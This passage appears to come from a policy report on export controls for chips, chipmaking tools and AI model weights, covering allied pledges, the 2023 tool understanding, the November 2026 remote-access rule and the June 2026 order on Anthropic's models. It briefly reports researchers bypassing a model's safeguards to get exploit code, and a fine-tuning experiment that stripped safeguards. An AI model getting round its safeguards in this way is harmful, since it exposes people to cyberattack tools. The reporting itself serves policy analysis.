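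- **By production.** Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign product can fall under US controls even if it contains no American parts. It is enough that the maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose main equipment derives from them. The product must also be going to a country or buyer that the rule specifies.

In 2020, BIS showed how powerful the second method was by applying the rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and stopped deliveries in September. Taiwan had made no pledge about Huawei, which was one of TSMC's largest customers. But TSMC could not make advanced chips without American tools and design software, which BIS could have cut off.

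BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method to chipmaking equipment. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), it added two foreign direct product rules, which took effect on 2 December 2024. Because almost every chip factory uses American equipment, a single chip inside a machine can bring that machine under the rules. In July 2024, Bloomberg had reported that US officials were warning allies they might use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron.

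BIS exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, largely because it could rely on their own export controls. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Israel. The Dutch exemption lets the Netherlands' licensing authority decide on most ASML exports as long as Washington finds its decisions acceptable. This gives the Netherlands a reason to stay close to US policy whether or not it has promised to.

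This leverage weakens if companies learn to do without American technology. Each use of the rule gives foreign toolmakers a reason to replace American parts, though doing so in the most advanced tools would take years.

### What each government wanted from the 2023 understanding

The best test of these incentives is the January 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The text is secret, but CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reconstructed much of it from officials' accounts, the US regulations and Dutch law.

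On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China without waiting for its allies. The restrictions covered 11 types of advanced tools for which China had no foreign substitute. CSIS judged that China would have needed decades to replace these tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. If American companies had to leave the Chinese market, their Dutch and Japanese competitors might for the first time have reason to develop the missing tools. The United States would then have lost the sales and created stronger rivals without slowing China down.

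Washington therefore asked its partners to stop their companies from replacing the withdrawn American tools, a practice officials call backfilling, and not to sell China advanced lithography machines. Sources told CSIS that the understanding covered both.

The Dutch and Japanese governments wanted secrecy because they feared Chinese retaliation. Some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because they still had details to settle. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had said in November 2022 that her country would make its own assessment instead of copying the American measures. Japan's trade minister said that his country's controls did not target any particular country.

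| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request or condition | No backfilling and no advanced lithography machines for China | Its own security assessment, and secrecy | Controls that did not name China, and secrecy |
| What it enacted | Licences for 11 types of advanced tools, then for more in 2023 | Licences for the better immersion machines and some deposition tools | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
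| Announced | October 2022 and October 2023 | 8 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 |
| In force | October 2022 and 17 November 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |

China retaliated anyway, announcing export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, days after the Netherlands published its regulation. The new rules were public, so Beijing could work out what had happened without seeing the understanding.

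### The gaps that remained

CSIS had expected the understanding to cover immersion machines in general, but the Dutch regulation left out two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States filled this gap with its October 2023 rule, which BIS (2023) brought into force that November. The rule set the permitted American content at zero for such machines going to advanced Chinese chip factories, unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list.

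That exception let the Netherlands regain control by adopting the restriction itself. It did so in September 2024, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to ship the two models. The Dutch government justified the change on security grounds, but it also had an interest in making its own decisions about Dutch exports.

The understanding also had gaps in scope. Chinese factories still needed servicing for machines they had already bought, and the United States kept pressing its allies to limit that servicing. CSIS also wanted Germany and South Korea to join, because Germany makes key components for chipmaking machines and South Korea makes some of the machines.

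Sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales went from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. About half of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports went there in early 2024. A US House committee reported in October 2025 that China had bought $38 billion of tools from the five largest makers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Those makers are ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American companies.

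These figures do not show that anyone broke the understanding. Most of the machines were older models that it apparently allowed, and some Chinese buyers were stockpiling before the next restriction. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. But partners can keep a promise about listed machines without achieving its purpose, because older machines can do more than the thresholds imply. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, which reportedly made it on immersion machines by exposing each layer several times.

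### The MATCH Act and Dutch entry into Pax Silica

Some members of Congress concluded that persuasion had not closed these gaps and proposed the MATCH Act. Under the bill, the United States would seek agreement with its allies on controls for chipmaking equipment, and could impose its own controls if they did not agree within 150 days. James Lewis, a former US official who worked on export-control diplomacy, argues in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA that 150 days is far too short, because the Wassenaar Arrangement took almost three years to negotiate.

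The 2023 understanding suggests that 150 days could be enough for a small group with a narrow aim to reach an agreement. The three governments reached theirs about 16 weeks after the American rules of October 2022. But the Dutch controls took effect 329 days after those rules, so even this relatively quick process would have missed a 150-day deadline that required finished legislation from the allies.

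Lewis also thinks threats will not persuade Europeans. Their main security problem is Russia, and Washington has spent the past year criticising NATO and appearing to accommodate Moscow. He adds that Europe has its own reasons to limit technology transfers to China, which it sees as a threat to its industries. He thinks the Act could make cooperation harder by turning a policy Europeans might have chosen for themselves into an American demand.

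His objection holds better for governments than for companies. A European minister may resent a threat and refuse to sign anything, but ASML still needs American components, as TSMC needed American tools in 2020. The more serious risk for Washington is that European governments will eventually decide that dependence on American parts takes away control of their own exports, and pay companies to replace those parts.

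The Dutch government has repeatedly objected that the Act infringes its strategic autonomy. The bill would limit ASML's sales and servicing of deep ultraviolet machines in China, including both immersion and older models. *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in June 2026 to lobby against it. He met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had told ASML a week earlier that he feared one of its top machines had reached China.

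On the same visit, Sjoerdsma announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica. He said membership would strengthen the country's trading position and let it work with others on economic security. IO+ describes the group as a forum where the two governments can negotiate, and notes that joining did not settle their dispute over the bill.

The threat may have helped produce the signature, given the timing, but the declaration was also easy to sign, since it imposed no export restrictions and Dutch companies such as ASM International hoped to gain from closer ties with American, Japanese and South Korean partners. By signing, the Netherlands showed Washington goodwill while it kept opposing the controls that would have cost it money. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, later expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco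 Declaration a week after the first ten, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Singapore's experience is a warning to governments that hope signing a pledge will protect them from new export controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, the same date that appears on the press release for new US chip controls (BIS, 2026). The agency filed the rule for public inspection the next day. It introduced a licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore.

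The rule's text makes it effective on the day it is published in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirm was 19 November. Accounts of the date differ because some lawyers wrote before the rule was published.

The rule's first main control concerns remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre over the internet. Chinese companies have rented a lot of computing power this way. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

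A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. The 125 servers in the earlier example exceed that total, so they would need a licence even if they were installed in Norway and the Chinese operator only rented them.

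An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading servers over several sites, because BIS adds up data centres that work as one system. According to WilmerHale, the threshold is less than half the amount companies could have exported without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's unenforced plan for worldwide chip controls. American-owned data centres must comply too. BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as product suggestions in an online shop, if the supplier reports it.

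The second control applies to chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the customer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The commerce secretary may add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

### Pressure on governments as well as companies

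BIS already considers a government's enforcement record when it reviews applications for the five countries, as *Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power** reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The consequences it may consider include:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
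- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in US export controls;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign people or companies involved.

A government can become a target without breaking any promise, because it has too few inspectors to notice smuggling. The threat gives such a government a reason to hire more, but it could also discourage officials from reporting diversion they discover, if they expect Washington to treat the report as evidence that the government tolerated it.

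Like Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed the declaration and received strict treatment. Holland & Knight report that the rule also imposes a licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies, although the Bureau's summary names only the five. They add that chip designers based in Israel cannot obtain one of the two kinds of status that make it easier to have advanced chips manufactured.

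Singapore had signed Pax Silica and Malaysia had not, yet both received the same licence requirement. Signing may have helped Singapore in other ways, but it did not secure better terms at this stage. One reason may be that different parts of the US government handle the two policies, so a partner's goodwill with one department may not count for much with another. The State Department runs Pax Silica, whereas the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release.

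Malaysia shows how a government can respond to pressure without having made a pledge. Shortly before the rule appeared, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Later that month, his ministry had operators warned not to serve Megaspeed and related companies that Washington had blacklisted. Malaysia has domestic reasons to monitor data centres, such as their demand for electricity, but the warning followed an American decision so closely that pressure is the better explanation.

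### China's promises on rare earths

The United States and China have relied on simple reciprocity. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which carmakers and weapons makers need. At talks in Geneva in May, China promised to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures. American officials soon accused it of approving licences too slowly, and the United States restricted exports of chip-design software, among other things.

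The two governments met again in London in June, and China agreed to speed up the licences. Its magnet exports rose from about 1,240 tonnes in May to about 3,190 in June. In early July the United States lifted its restriction on the software. No court took part, and neither side had reason to trust the other. Each held something the other needed, and monthly customs figures showed whether China was delivering.

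On 30 September 2025, BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed companies. China announced much wider rare-earth controls in October. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each side agreed to suspend its measure for a year. BIS stayed the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). It then extended the stay to 10 January 2027 to match a two-month extension of the trade truce (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

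Crowell & Moring point out that BIS has only suspended the rule and can reinstate it without further notice. This makes the promise fragile, but it also makes it effective, because the United States could respond within days if China stopped issuing licences. Pledges among allies are harder to enforce this way, because a government that withholds chips from a partner also harms the coalition it is trying to build.

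The United States weakened the pledges when it suspended a security control to obtain minerals while asking its partners to maintain controls that reduce their sales. The Dutch government could reasonably wonder whether Washington might trade away the next restriction after ASML had already lost customers because of it.

### What studies of arms sales found

The EU's Code of Conduct on Arms Exports is better evidence of what a pledge achieves by itself, because no powerful state threatened to cut off members that ignored it. One of its criteria was respect for human rights in the buyer's country, so researchers can compare arms sales with buyers' human rights records.

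In *The Organized Hypocrisy of Ethical Foreign Policy* (2010), Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer studied deliveries of major conventional weapons by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States after the Cold War. They used statistical models to separate the effects of a buyer's human rights record and political system from other influences. Governments that abused human rights were no less likely to receive weapons, and if anything somewhat more likely. Only the United States was less likely to supply autocracies, and it was the only one of the four that had not adopted the EU Code of Conduct on Arms Exports.

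The political scientist Jennifer Erickson reached a similar conclusion in *Market Imperative Meets Normative Power* (2013), which covers both small arms and major weapons. EU governments were willing to adopt common standards, but she found little sign that the standards changed whom they supplied. In her view, governments supported arms-export rules largely for the sake of their reputation and were more likely to change their practice when a scandal at home made a sale embarrassing.

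Both studies used data that ended in the early or mid-2000s, so they cover only the code's first few years, not the period after it became law in 2008. Arms deliveries can also follow contracts by several years, which makes early effects hard to detect. Sales figures also omit orders that companies never sought because they expected a refusal. The studies are good evidence that the code did not quickly transform European arms sales, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

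Erickson found more compliance with arms embargoes. Between 1981 and 2004, exporters on average reduced their sales to embargoed countries. Complying with an embargo means stopping sales to a named country, whereas complying with the code meant judging a risk. Many embargoes were also legally binding, so her results cannot show whether clear wording or legal force made the difference.

A comparable study of Wassenaar would be very difficult while its denial notices stay confidential.

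### Separating the pledge from pressure and shared interest

A pledge has an effect only if a government acts differently than it would have without one. Checking whether the government changed its behavior before or after the pledge helps to show whether the pledge mattered, as does comparing that government with others that faced the same pressure but made no pledge.

| Conduct | Was there a pledge? | Most likely cause |
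|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal to license EUV machines for China from 2019 | None specific to these sales beyond Wassenaar | US pressure and Dutch security concerns |
| TSMC's break with Huawei in 2020 | No | The foreign direct product rule |
| Dutch and Japanese tool controls in 2023 | Yes | Shared interest and US pressure, coordinated by the understanding |
| Dutch licensing of two older ASML models in 2024 | Unknown, since the text is secret | A wish to replace US control with Dutch control |
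| Chinese rare-earth licences in mid-2025 | Yes | Reciprocity |
| Malaysia's warning about Megaspeed in 2026 | No known pledge | US pressure |

The 2023 understanding probably made a difference of its own. Japan and the Netherlands could have imposed such controls earlier but had not. Each had a reason to hesitate, because its companies might lose Chinese customers to competitors in the other country or the United States. Once all three had agreed, each could expect the others to accept similar losses. That expectation explains the timing of the Japanese and Dutch announcements, which came within a month of each other, better than pressure or security concerns alone would.

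The pledge seems to have stopped having an effect roughly where the partners' interests diverged. The Netherlands controlled exports of ASML's better immersion machines but, to bring in revenue, left the older ones uncontrolled until the United States claimed control over them. Secrecy may hide other restraint, such as licences that the Dutch refused after a quiet American request. The partial revocation of ASML's licence at the end of 2023 may be an example, but if the Dutch agreed because the United States could impose its own controls, it is hard to credit the pledge.

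The AI declarations will be harder to assess because they list no goods or buyers to check a government's decisions against. The most convincing evidence would be a signatory refusing a profitable sale that it had allowed before signing and that US law did not already restrict. For example, Japan could refuse to sell China a chipmaking chemical that it makes without American technology, at its partners' request and without any threat from Washington.

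## How pledges apply to model weights

The AI declarations cover model weights as well as chips, because the San Francisco Declaration's definition of sensitive technologies includes software and knowledge. But governments designed export licensing for goods, and weights differ from goods at each point where a licensing authority might act.

### Weights and chips compared

| | AI chips | Weights of a closed model |
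|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | Crates with customs papers | A file, usually sent over the internet |
| Who can see it | Customs officers, carriers, insurers and the chipmaker | The sender and the recipient |
| Can the exporting state recall it? | Sometimes, while the goods are in transit | No, because the recipient can keep copies |
| Who can supply it | A few companies that depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands | Any developer with a comparable model, in practice mostly American and Chinese ones |

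Sending the 140 gigabytes of Llama 2 70B's weights would take about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. The sender would normally encrypt the file, so a network operator could not tell it from a company backup. The licensing authority therefore depends on the developer to apply for a licence and to guard the file against theft.

Partners would also find it hard to check each other's compliance. In 2025 Washington could see from monthly customs figures whether China was keeping its promise on rare earths, but customs services do not record file transfers. If a British developer sent its weights to a Chinese company, the United States would probably find out only through an informant or an intelligence service.

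The biggest problem for a pledge on model weights is that a single developer can supply everyone. Once it publishes its weights, anyone in the world can get them for free. By contrast, each chip can go to only one buyer, so a Chinese company that cannot buy 1,000 H100s has to find 1,000 other chips.

### The US control of January 2025

BIS first tried to require export licenses for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's entry 4E091 covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The count included fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model.

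An H100 performs at most 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, the 1,000 chips in the earlier example's 125 servers would need more than three years to reach the threshold, while a cluster of 100,000 would need about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely reach their peak rate. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model had exceeded the threshold.

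The entry did not cover:

- weights that the developer had published;
- closed models built on published weights, if the additional training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher;
- closed models that had used less training than the most powerful published model.

Because of the last exclusion, the threshold would rise as developers published larger models. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. This was sensible, since there is little point in controlling a model worse than one anyone can download. But BIS compared models only by their training operations. If a Chinese developer published a model that matched an American one with a quarter of the training operations, the American weights would still have needed a licence, even though anyone could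 download an equivalent.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial outside a short list of allies. As an exception, companies based in the listed countries could receive weights there without a licence, on certain conditions. Five of the nine governments that later signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States were not on the list: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

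The rule also covered models trained abroad. Under a new foreign direct product rule, weights fell under US controls if the developer had trained them on certain US-controlled chips. A French company that trained a large enough closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Almost every advanced developer outside China uses such chips, so BIS was claiming control over most of the world's future frontier models.

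BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

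The formal rescission took another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The National Law Review pointed out that BIS could have revived the control on weights without notice by deciding to enforce it. BIS could no longer do so after it removed the control, 4E091, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

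### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

BIS did not use the dormant entry when it wanted to restrict a model in June 2026. On 9 June, the American AI company Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on a named company. Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either version. Fortune (2026) reported that this applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

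Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone who could use Kimi K2.7. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

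The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS factual grounds for concern about such users, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to explain what they called a significant new application of export controls.

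Kessler said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need interagency review, and that this one had not had it. The State Department, which runs Pax Silica, therefore had no formal opportunity to object on behalf of its partners.

Those partners had reason to complain, because signatories to the Pax Silica Declaration had said they "will endeavor" to share AI technology with trusted partners. The June order explicitly covered nationals of allied countries (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so Japanese and British customers lost Fable 5 on the same terms as anyone else. "Endeavor" is too weak a word for the order to count as a broken promise, but the order shows how little the promise protected them. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned, with President Trump present, that if the United States could switch models off overnight, it would harm both the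 economies that build on them and the companies that sell them.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, he first exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reported. Anthropic described the approved partners as US organisations, which would mean that their Canadian employees could use Mythos 5 before Canada's cyber-defence agency could.

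On 30 June a further letter withdrew the licence requirement for both versions, according to Cyber Security News (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government early access to future models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government. Access for allied users therefore depended on an informal agreement between Anthropic and the US government, even though the law no longer required a licence.

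### Whether remote access is an export

Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet to a model running on servers that the company controls or rents, and only the answers go back. In its letter, BIS for the first time treated this remote access as an export, although Anthropic had not offered to send customers any weights.

Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone a model's weights is probably such a release, because the weights and the model's design together make up the whole working model. Letting a foreign engineer in California handle controlled weights could therefore require a licence.

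According to the essay, answering a customer's requests is probably not a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. US deemed export rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But a distilled model is an imitation of the original, and making one takes a lot of work, so the comparison with object code favours the customer. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to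 develop a controlled item. This argument works better for instructions on building a weapon than for a ban on the whole model, and the letter did not name any such answers.

A lawsuit almost forced a court to decide whether access to a model is an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports Legion's claim that losing Fable 5 did immediate and irreparable harm. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, one of the few challenges that US law allows against an export control. It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (7 July 2026). No judge ruled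 on the question, so BIS could claim in another letter that access is an export.

For a government deciding what to permit, the three ways of supplying a model carry different risks:

| | Sending weights to one buyer | Giving remote access | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | A complete copy | Answers | A complete copy, for anyone |
| Can the developer monitor use? | No | Yes | No |
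| Can the developer stop use later? | No | Yes | No |
| US position after November 2026 | No list entry, but the buyer or use can trigger a licence requirement | Disputed | Generally outside export controls |

A government that trusts a partner now but may not later would prefer to give it remote access to a model rather than the weights. The partner would prefer to hold the weights itself, as events in June 2026 showed.

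The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips may also limit access to models indirectly. WilmerHale read it as applying when a supplier knows that a data centre's permitted customer may train or provide AI models for a Chinese company. On that reading, a Singapore developer that let Chinese companies use its model could cause licensing problems for the data centre it rents, even though it exported no weights.

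### The dispute over open-weight models

Chinese developers kept releasing models while Fable 5 was unavailable. In mid-June Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. In May it had judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the leaders.

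If these estimates are right, a pledge by the United States and its partners to withhold their best weights would keep a hostile buyer roughly six to eight months behind. That delay can be valuable when, for example, a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids, because defenders can use the time to repair them. But the benefit shrinks as the gap closes, and the developers that comply lose sales throughout.

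A pledge on model weights that included both the United States and China would cover almost all frontier AI development. The National Law Review reports that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for that development and, by one count, produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. A restriction on weights would therefore need fewer governments than one on chipmaking tools, but one of them would have to be China, which the present pledges are largely meant to guard against.

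Some signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, including the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, already depend on Chinese weights. The Emirati reasoning model K2 Think is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION moved to a newer version of Qwen. A large part of the attraction is that a model running on a country's own servers keeps working whatever Washington or Beijing decides.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more broadly for open weights. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Countries without these chips cannot train an advanced model, but they can download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own languages and laws. If rich countries restrict access, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, foreign clouds and other unsupervised channels.

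Publishing weights also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined them. He answers that the experiment also worked on a closed model whose developer sold fine-tuning as a service, so restricting publication would not solve the problem. This is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can inspect the training examples and close the account, while the developer of an open one can do nothing about copies it has already released. His evidence shows more clearly that one country's restriction will leak than that developers should publish their most capable models.

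### Which governments control weights now

No government appears to have a control-list entry for model weights. The United States had the only well-known one and removed it. The EU and British lists cover advanced chips but do not name weights. Since 2020, China has restricted exports of some AI techniques, such as recommendation algorithms, but its leading developers still publish weights.

The US government still has other powers, including its end-use controls. The January 2026 rule on chips for China requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. Kessler also warned in July that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer bypassed the government's voluntary scheme for examining new models before release, according to S&P Global.

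Among multilateral texts, the Wassenaar list comes closest to covering model weights, with its entry for software specially designed to control or deliver certain hacking tools. A general-purpose model can help an attacker, but its developer could reasonably say that it was not specially designed for that. Wassenaar's controls also exempt software and technology in the public domain, so new entries for weights would not cover published models unless members changed that exemption.

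The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct recommends that developers protect model weights against theft, but it does not recommend that governments license their export. The Pax Silica Declaration mentions "frontier foundation models" but contains no commitment to withhold them from anyone.

### What a signatory would have to enact

Suppose a British company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the Chinese operator from the earlier example offers to buy a copy of the weights. The United Kingdom has signed both AI declarations and wants to stop the sale. At present the company would not normally need to apply for a licence, so officials would have no application to refuse, unless they had grounds to use a control on weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes.

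The British government would first have to put weights on its control list. Section 5 of the Export Control Act 2002 allows this where exports could damage national security, and article 9 of Regulation 2021/821 gives EU member states a similar power. The entry would need a threshold and would have to cover compressed and fine-tuned copies, or a company could alter the file slightly and sell that instead. British law already lets the government control electronic transfers of software and technology abroad, so that part would need little change. The government would have to decide separately whether the control covered remote access and foreign employees in Britain.

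Publication is harder to control than direct sales. If the entry exempted published weights, as 4E091 did, the company could be refused a licence for one Chinese buyer and then post the file online, where any Chinese buyer could download it. Few companies would give away a valuable model to get around a refusal, but a developer that already planned to publish would escape the control. Under section 8 of the Act, the government can stop people making information generally available to the public only if the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. To control publication as well, ministers would therefore have to show why a licence requirement for direct sales was not enough.

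The licensing authority would also need a policy for deciding applications and a way to detect unlicensed exports. For example, developers might have to keep records of who holds copies and report thefts. Even then, the control might cover only exports from the United Kingdom. If the company trained the model in a data centre in Norway and sent the weights from there, the control might not apply, because Britain has no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule.

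The United States could move much faster. BIS could bring back an entry for weights by interim rule, or use 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the list, as Mayer Brown suggests. It could also stop a single American developer by letter, as it did with Anthropic three days after a release.

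## Ways to make the commitments firmer

Governments could make their commitments on chip exports firmer by turning them into a treaty or by keeping them as pledges with more demanding terms. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal showed in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that these are separate choices. They assess a commitment by whether it is legally binding, how precisely it describes what states must do, and whether the states let a third party interpret and apply it. The AI declarations are weak on all three counts. The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines are also non-binding, but they are precise enough that the United States had to reinterpret them before it could sell large drones more freely.

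### Pledge or treaty

Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) makes the usual case for pledges, which is that governments can conclude them quickly, keep them secret, revise them easily and avoid ratification. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools had the first two advantages, since the three governments reached it in about 16 weeks and have never published it.

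Chip controls need to be easy to revise. BIS replaced its first measure of computing power with TPP after only a year because exporters could not work with the old one. If the old measure had been in a treaty, the parties would have had to negotiate an amendment, and some would have needed parliamentary approval. Ratification can also fail. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and the United States has never ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which it signed in 2013.

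Lipson thought treaties were firmer than pledges mainly because a government that signs a treaty is publicly staking more of its reputation on keeping it. He did not think treaties were much easier to enforce.

According to Abbott and Snidal, the case for binding terms is strongest when states gain a lot from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, especially if cheating is hard to detect. A treaty can also help officials commit other parts of their own government. This would be useful in Washington, where the State Department runs Pax Silica but the Commerce Department issues the licences.

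A non-binding pledge is enough if governments already want to refuse a sale and only need to know that their partners will refuse it too. Binding terms are worth the effort if a government would prefer to sell while its partners refuse. The 2023 understanding was closer to the first situation, at least for the most advanced tools, and the H200 sales were closer to the second.

In the earlier example, Japan had a 25% chance of discovering a secret Dutch sale that earned €200 million. To deter that sale, a treaty would have to raise the cost of discovery from €600 million to more than €800 million, because 25% of €800 million is €200 million. A duty to report licences could also deter it, by raising the chance of discovery above one in three. The reporting duty is probably easier to arrange, because ministers can decide what they tell other governments but not how much those governments will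 care about a breach of law.

Making a pledge binding can also weaken its terms, because some governments may not agree to strong ones if they fear being held to them. Seven EU member states had reservations about Pax Silica even though it is a non-binding declaration.

### A smaller regime of supplier states

Wolf and Weinstein proposed a new export-control regime for a core group of allies. It would work alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block changes to the list, and could pursue aims outside Wassenaar's mandate, such as keeping commercial technology from governments that use it to abuse human rights. They observed that the allies' coordination against Russia since 2022 already worked much like a regime, but feared that it would fade unless governments built it into their laws, budgets and official routines.

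CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written soon after the US chip controls of October 2022, recommends a new regime that includes Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which have large chip industries but do not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members would agree on a list of advanced technologies, notify each other of exports in advance and coordinate checks on end users.

Wolf and Weinstein report that officials and others usually objected to a formal regime on the grounds that export-control agencies were too busy, that no country had a clear vision of it, or that members would fear Chinese retaliation. Wolf and Weinstein reply that the agencies should ask their legislatures for more staff, and that every alternative would eventually cost more. The fear of retaliation is harder to answer, because China retaliated in 2023 even though the understanding was secret, and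 a formal regime would give it a more visible target.

Members would still decide each licence alone, which is the bigger weakness. Advance notice would let a partner object in time, but CSIS does not propose a rule for when members should refuse a licence.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

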